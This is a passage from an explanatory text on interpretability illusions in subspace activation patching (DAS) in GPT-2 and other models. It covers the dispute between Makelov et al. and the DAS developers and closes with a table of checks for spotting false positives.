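| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |

Judged by the output alone, the fourth direction is as good as the third. To see why, write Δ for the difference between the two hidden vectors and w for the output weights. In a linear network, patching along v changes the output by

(Δ · v)(w · v)

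The first factor measures how much the inputs differ along v, and the second measures how strongly the output depends on v. A direction that mixes two units can get the first factor from one unit and the second from the other, so patching it can change the output even if patching either unit alone does not. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

### The same effect in GPT-2 small

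In a transformer, the residual stream can act as the third unit by carrying a signal past an MLP that doesn't use it. Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They chose the layer 8 MLP, which sits between the inhibition heads that send the repeated name's position and the name movers that read it. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little.

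The researchers used DAS to find one direction among this MLP's 3,072 neurons and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names. This patching should make the model give the wrong name.

They then split each direction into a part that can affect later layers and a part that cannot. The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 stream dimensions, so it sends at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity to zero. Every stream dimension can affect at least one later head, so for directions in the stream they split by whether a part could affect the queries of the three main name movers. They rescaled each part to length 1 and patched along it separately.

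| What they patched | Fall in the logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its readable part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its unreadable part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its readable part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its unreadable part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

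A fall of 100 per cent would make the two names equally likely. When the part that later layers can't read is removed, the MLP direction loses most of its effect, while the stream direction keeps most of its effect. We would expect the MLP result if the unreadable part supplies the variation and the readable part supplies the effect.

The result isn't limited to single directions. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP lowered the logit difference by 62 per cent, but only by 17 per cent once the researchers separated the subspace's readable and unreadable parts. They also trained DAS on an MLP with random weights and added the change caused by the patch to the real MLP's output. This lowered the logit difference more than the original direction did. An untrained MLP can therefore supply such a direction, provided that the MLP lies between components that communicate through the residual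 stream.

Makelov and colleagues expect these directions to be common for the same reason. An MLP between two such components receives the signal, so the activity of some of its neurons will vary with the signal. The MLP's output matrix can write along almost any direction in the residual stream, including the one the later component reads.

They found a similar pattern for facts in GPT2-XL. Patching along one learned direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they patched only the readable part of that direction or the whole MLP. They also showed that such patches are closely related to a method that edits facts by slightly changing an MLP's output matrix. This may explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them.

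### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agree that directions like the one in the MLP will be common and that Makelov et al.'s work raises important questions about the geometry of activations. But they reject the word "illusion", arguing that these directions are normal in distributed representations. Nothing keeps a network's activations out of the dimensions that its next layer ignores, so even a good direction will usually have a part that the next layer can't read.

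Their example is the third unit in the small network. The readable part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that part changes the output by only 0.8 instead of 4. By this test, even the unit that the network uses to produce its output would count as an illusion.

This calculation leaves the readable part at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. Rescaling restores the full effect of 4, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the loss larger. But rescaling also restores the full effect for (1, 1, 0)/√2. The output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), so every readable part lies along it and the test can't distinguish the two cases. Wu and colleagues' objection is therefore right about this network, but for a different reason than the one they give. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768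 dimensions.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments. GPT-2 gets about 92 per cent of these sentences right, so they regard a patch that switches 4.2 per cent of answers as a failure to find anything. They point out that the logit difference can halve without any real change in behaviour, for example when a probability moves from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is a fair warning about the metric, but GPT-2's average logit difference started much higher, at about 3.5. This corresponds to odds of 33 to 1 for the right name, which a fall of 46.7 per cent would reduce to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several heads carry the position signal, so a single component can matter even if patching it alone doesn't switch the answer.

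The criticism is stronger for the factual experiment, because the researchers trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. The training may therefore have fitted the direction only to produce that answer. The experiment with names does not have this problem, because its test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2, they found interchange accuracies of 70 per cent in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP, close to the original results. The remaining dispute is about what the MLP direction means. In the small network, (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4 and (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4. We could say that the first two units do nothing, or that they contain two signals that always cancel. Both sides note that rotating the hidden units can make the "illusory" direction the one that carries x, so we can't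 tell from the network's behaviour which description is right.

Makelov and colleagues think cancellation is the less likely explanation in GPT-2. It would have to be nearly exact in many MLPs, and a suitable direction can exist even with random weights. This is a good argument against the claim that the MLP computes the name's position, but it is consistent with the weaker claim that a researcher can influence the answer through the MLP.

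### When one direction does more than the whole activation

In the GPT-2 results, patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, while patching the whole MLP had almost none. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains when this happens. If we divide an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. So one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the other parts is in the opposite direction.

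For a single pair of prompts, the largest effect that any one direction can have is approximately

½(w · Δ + |w||Δ|)

where w is now the gradient of the output. In the small network this is 8.3, while replacing all three hidden units changes the output by only 4. The best direction lies halfway between w and Δ, so it combines what the output reads with what the inputs vary. A training objective that always rewards a larger effect will move towards it.

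Subspace patching can give a false positive even at the model's last state, after which only normalisation and the output matrix remain. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching that state along a direction learned by DAS changed the predicted sentiment of film reviews three times as much as replacing the entire input did. Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, instead of maximising the probability of the expected answer. Across fourteen models, this removed most of the excess effect.

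The same caution applies to the successful direction in GPT-2's residual stream. Patching it lowered the logit difference by 140.7 per cent, compared with 123.6 per cent for patching the whole stream, but the larger drop isn't evidence that the direction isolates the name's position more cleanly.

In a linear network, projecting onto a direction taken from a later unit's weights can't produce this kind of excess, though projecting onto a direction learned from the output can. If v is the unit's own read direction, scaled to length 1, then (Δ · v)(w · v) equals w · Δ, which is the effect of patching the whole activation.

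### Activations the model never produces

Most patches create activations that the model would not produce on its own. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that patching coordinates will eventually do this for almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also found that mean-difference patching, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and a version of DAS shift activations away from the natural ones in practice.

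Patching that moves activations outside their natural range is harmless if later layers ignore the change, but it can mislead if the change activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues reduced these shifts in a 7-billion-parameter model by adding a penalty to DAS, without lowering its accuracy. But the penalty doesn't distinguish harmless shifts from misleading ones.

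Distance from natural activations alone can't be used to tell a correct patch from a false one either. In the small network, natural activations have the form (t, 0, t). The correct patch gives (1, 0, 5), which is 2.83 away from the nearest natural activation. The false patch gives (3, 2, 1), which is 2.45 away.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found the same problem in language models by planting hidden pathways in four of them, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could activate when an intervention pushed later activations beyond their usual values. Switching the pathways off showed which successful patches depended on them. On a pronoun-choice task, two measures of distance from natural activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying these patches, where 0.5 is chance, because the false successes tended to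 be closer to natural activations than the real ones.

DAS often found the planted pathways. For pathways that push individual neurons outside their normal range, the pathways produced more than half of the effect in 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes on pronouns. On subject-verb agreement, the share of successes ranged from 0.2 to 76 per cent, depending on the model and the pathway. Liu and Chen designed the pathways to be effective, so these figures don't show how often DAS makes this mistake in ordinary models.

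After the patch, their own test limits each later MLP neuron to the range it has when the model gives the same answer naturally, then measures how much of the answer's logit difference disappears. The test identified false successes with scores of 0.82 to 1.00 when individual neurons left their normal range. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, scoring between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of neuron activity with similar natural ones helped in some cases, but not for pronouns in Qwen.

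In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successes with standard patching methods depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. The exceptions came from Qwen, where about 30 per cent of DAS's successes on subject-verb agreement failed the test when the researchers prevented DAS from using the most obvious directions. These are only suspected false positives, because nobody knows the true mechanism and later layers may react to the limits the test puts on neurons.

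The low rate for standard methods suggests only that they rarely produce false successes involving out-of-range neurons. With planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94 per cent of those false successes, but at most 2.6 per cent of the others. The test could also miss the MLP direction in GPT-2, because it limits only MLP neurons. That patch writes a signal the name movers normally read and works through their attention.

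### Checks to expect beside a successful patch

No single check covers all these cases, so a reader should look for several.

| Check | Warning sign | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the whole component at the same place | The learned direction has a much larger effect | Real signals within a component can cancel |
| Patch only the readable part, at length 1 | Most of the effect disappears | It needs a clear boundary between what later layers can and cannot read |
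| Use new examples and wording, and report both logits and answers | The effect doesn't transfer, or only one measure changes | A false direction can also generalise |
| Repeat the search with random weights in the component | The search works just as well | It tests the component, not each direction in it |
| Limit later neurons to their natural range | The effect disappears | It can miss unusual combinations and effects on attention |

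Researchers should also show which earlier components write along the direction without any patching. Makelov and colleagues projected the output of every attention head and MLP onto the residual-stream direction. Among the heads, only the inhibition heads wrote different amounts for the two name orders, which matches what Wang and colleagues had found by other methods. For the MLP direction, they projected the MLP's output onto the direction that most affects the name movers' attention. This projection depended only weakly on name order until they applied the patch, which made the dependence strong and reversed it. Most of the apparent signal therefore came from the patch itself.
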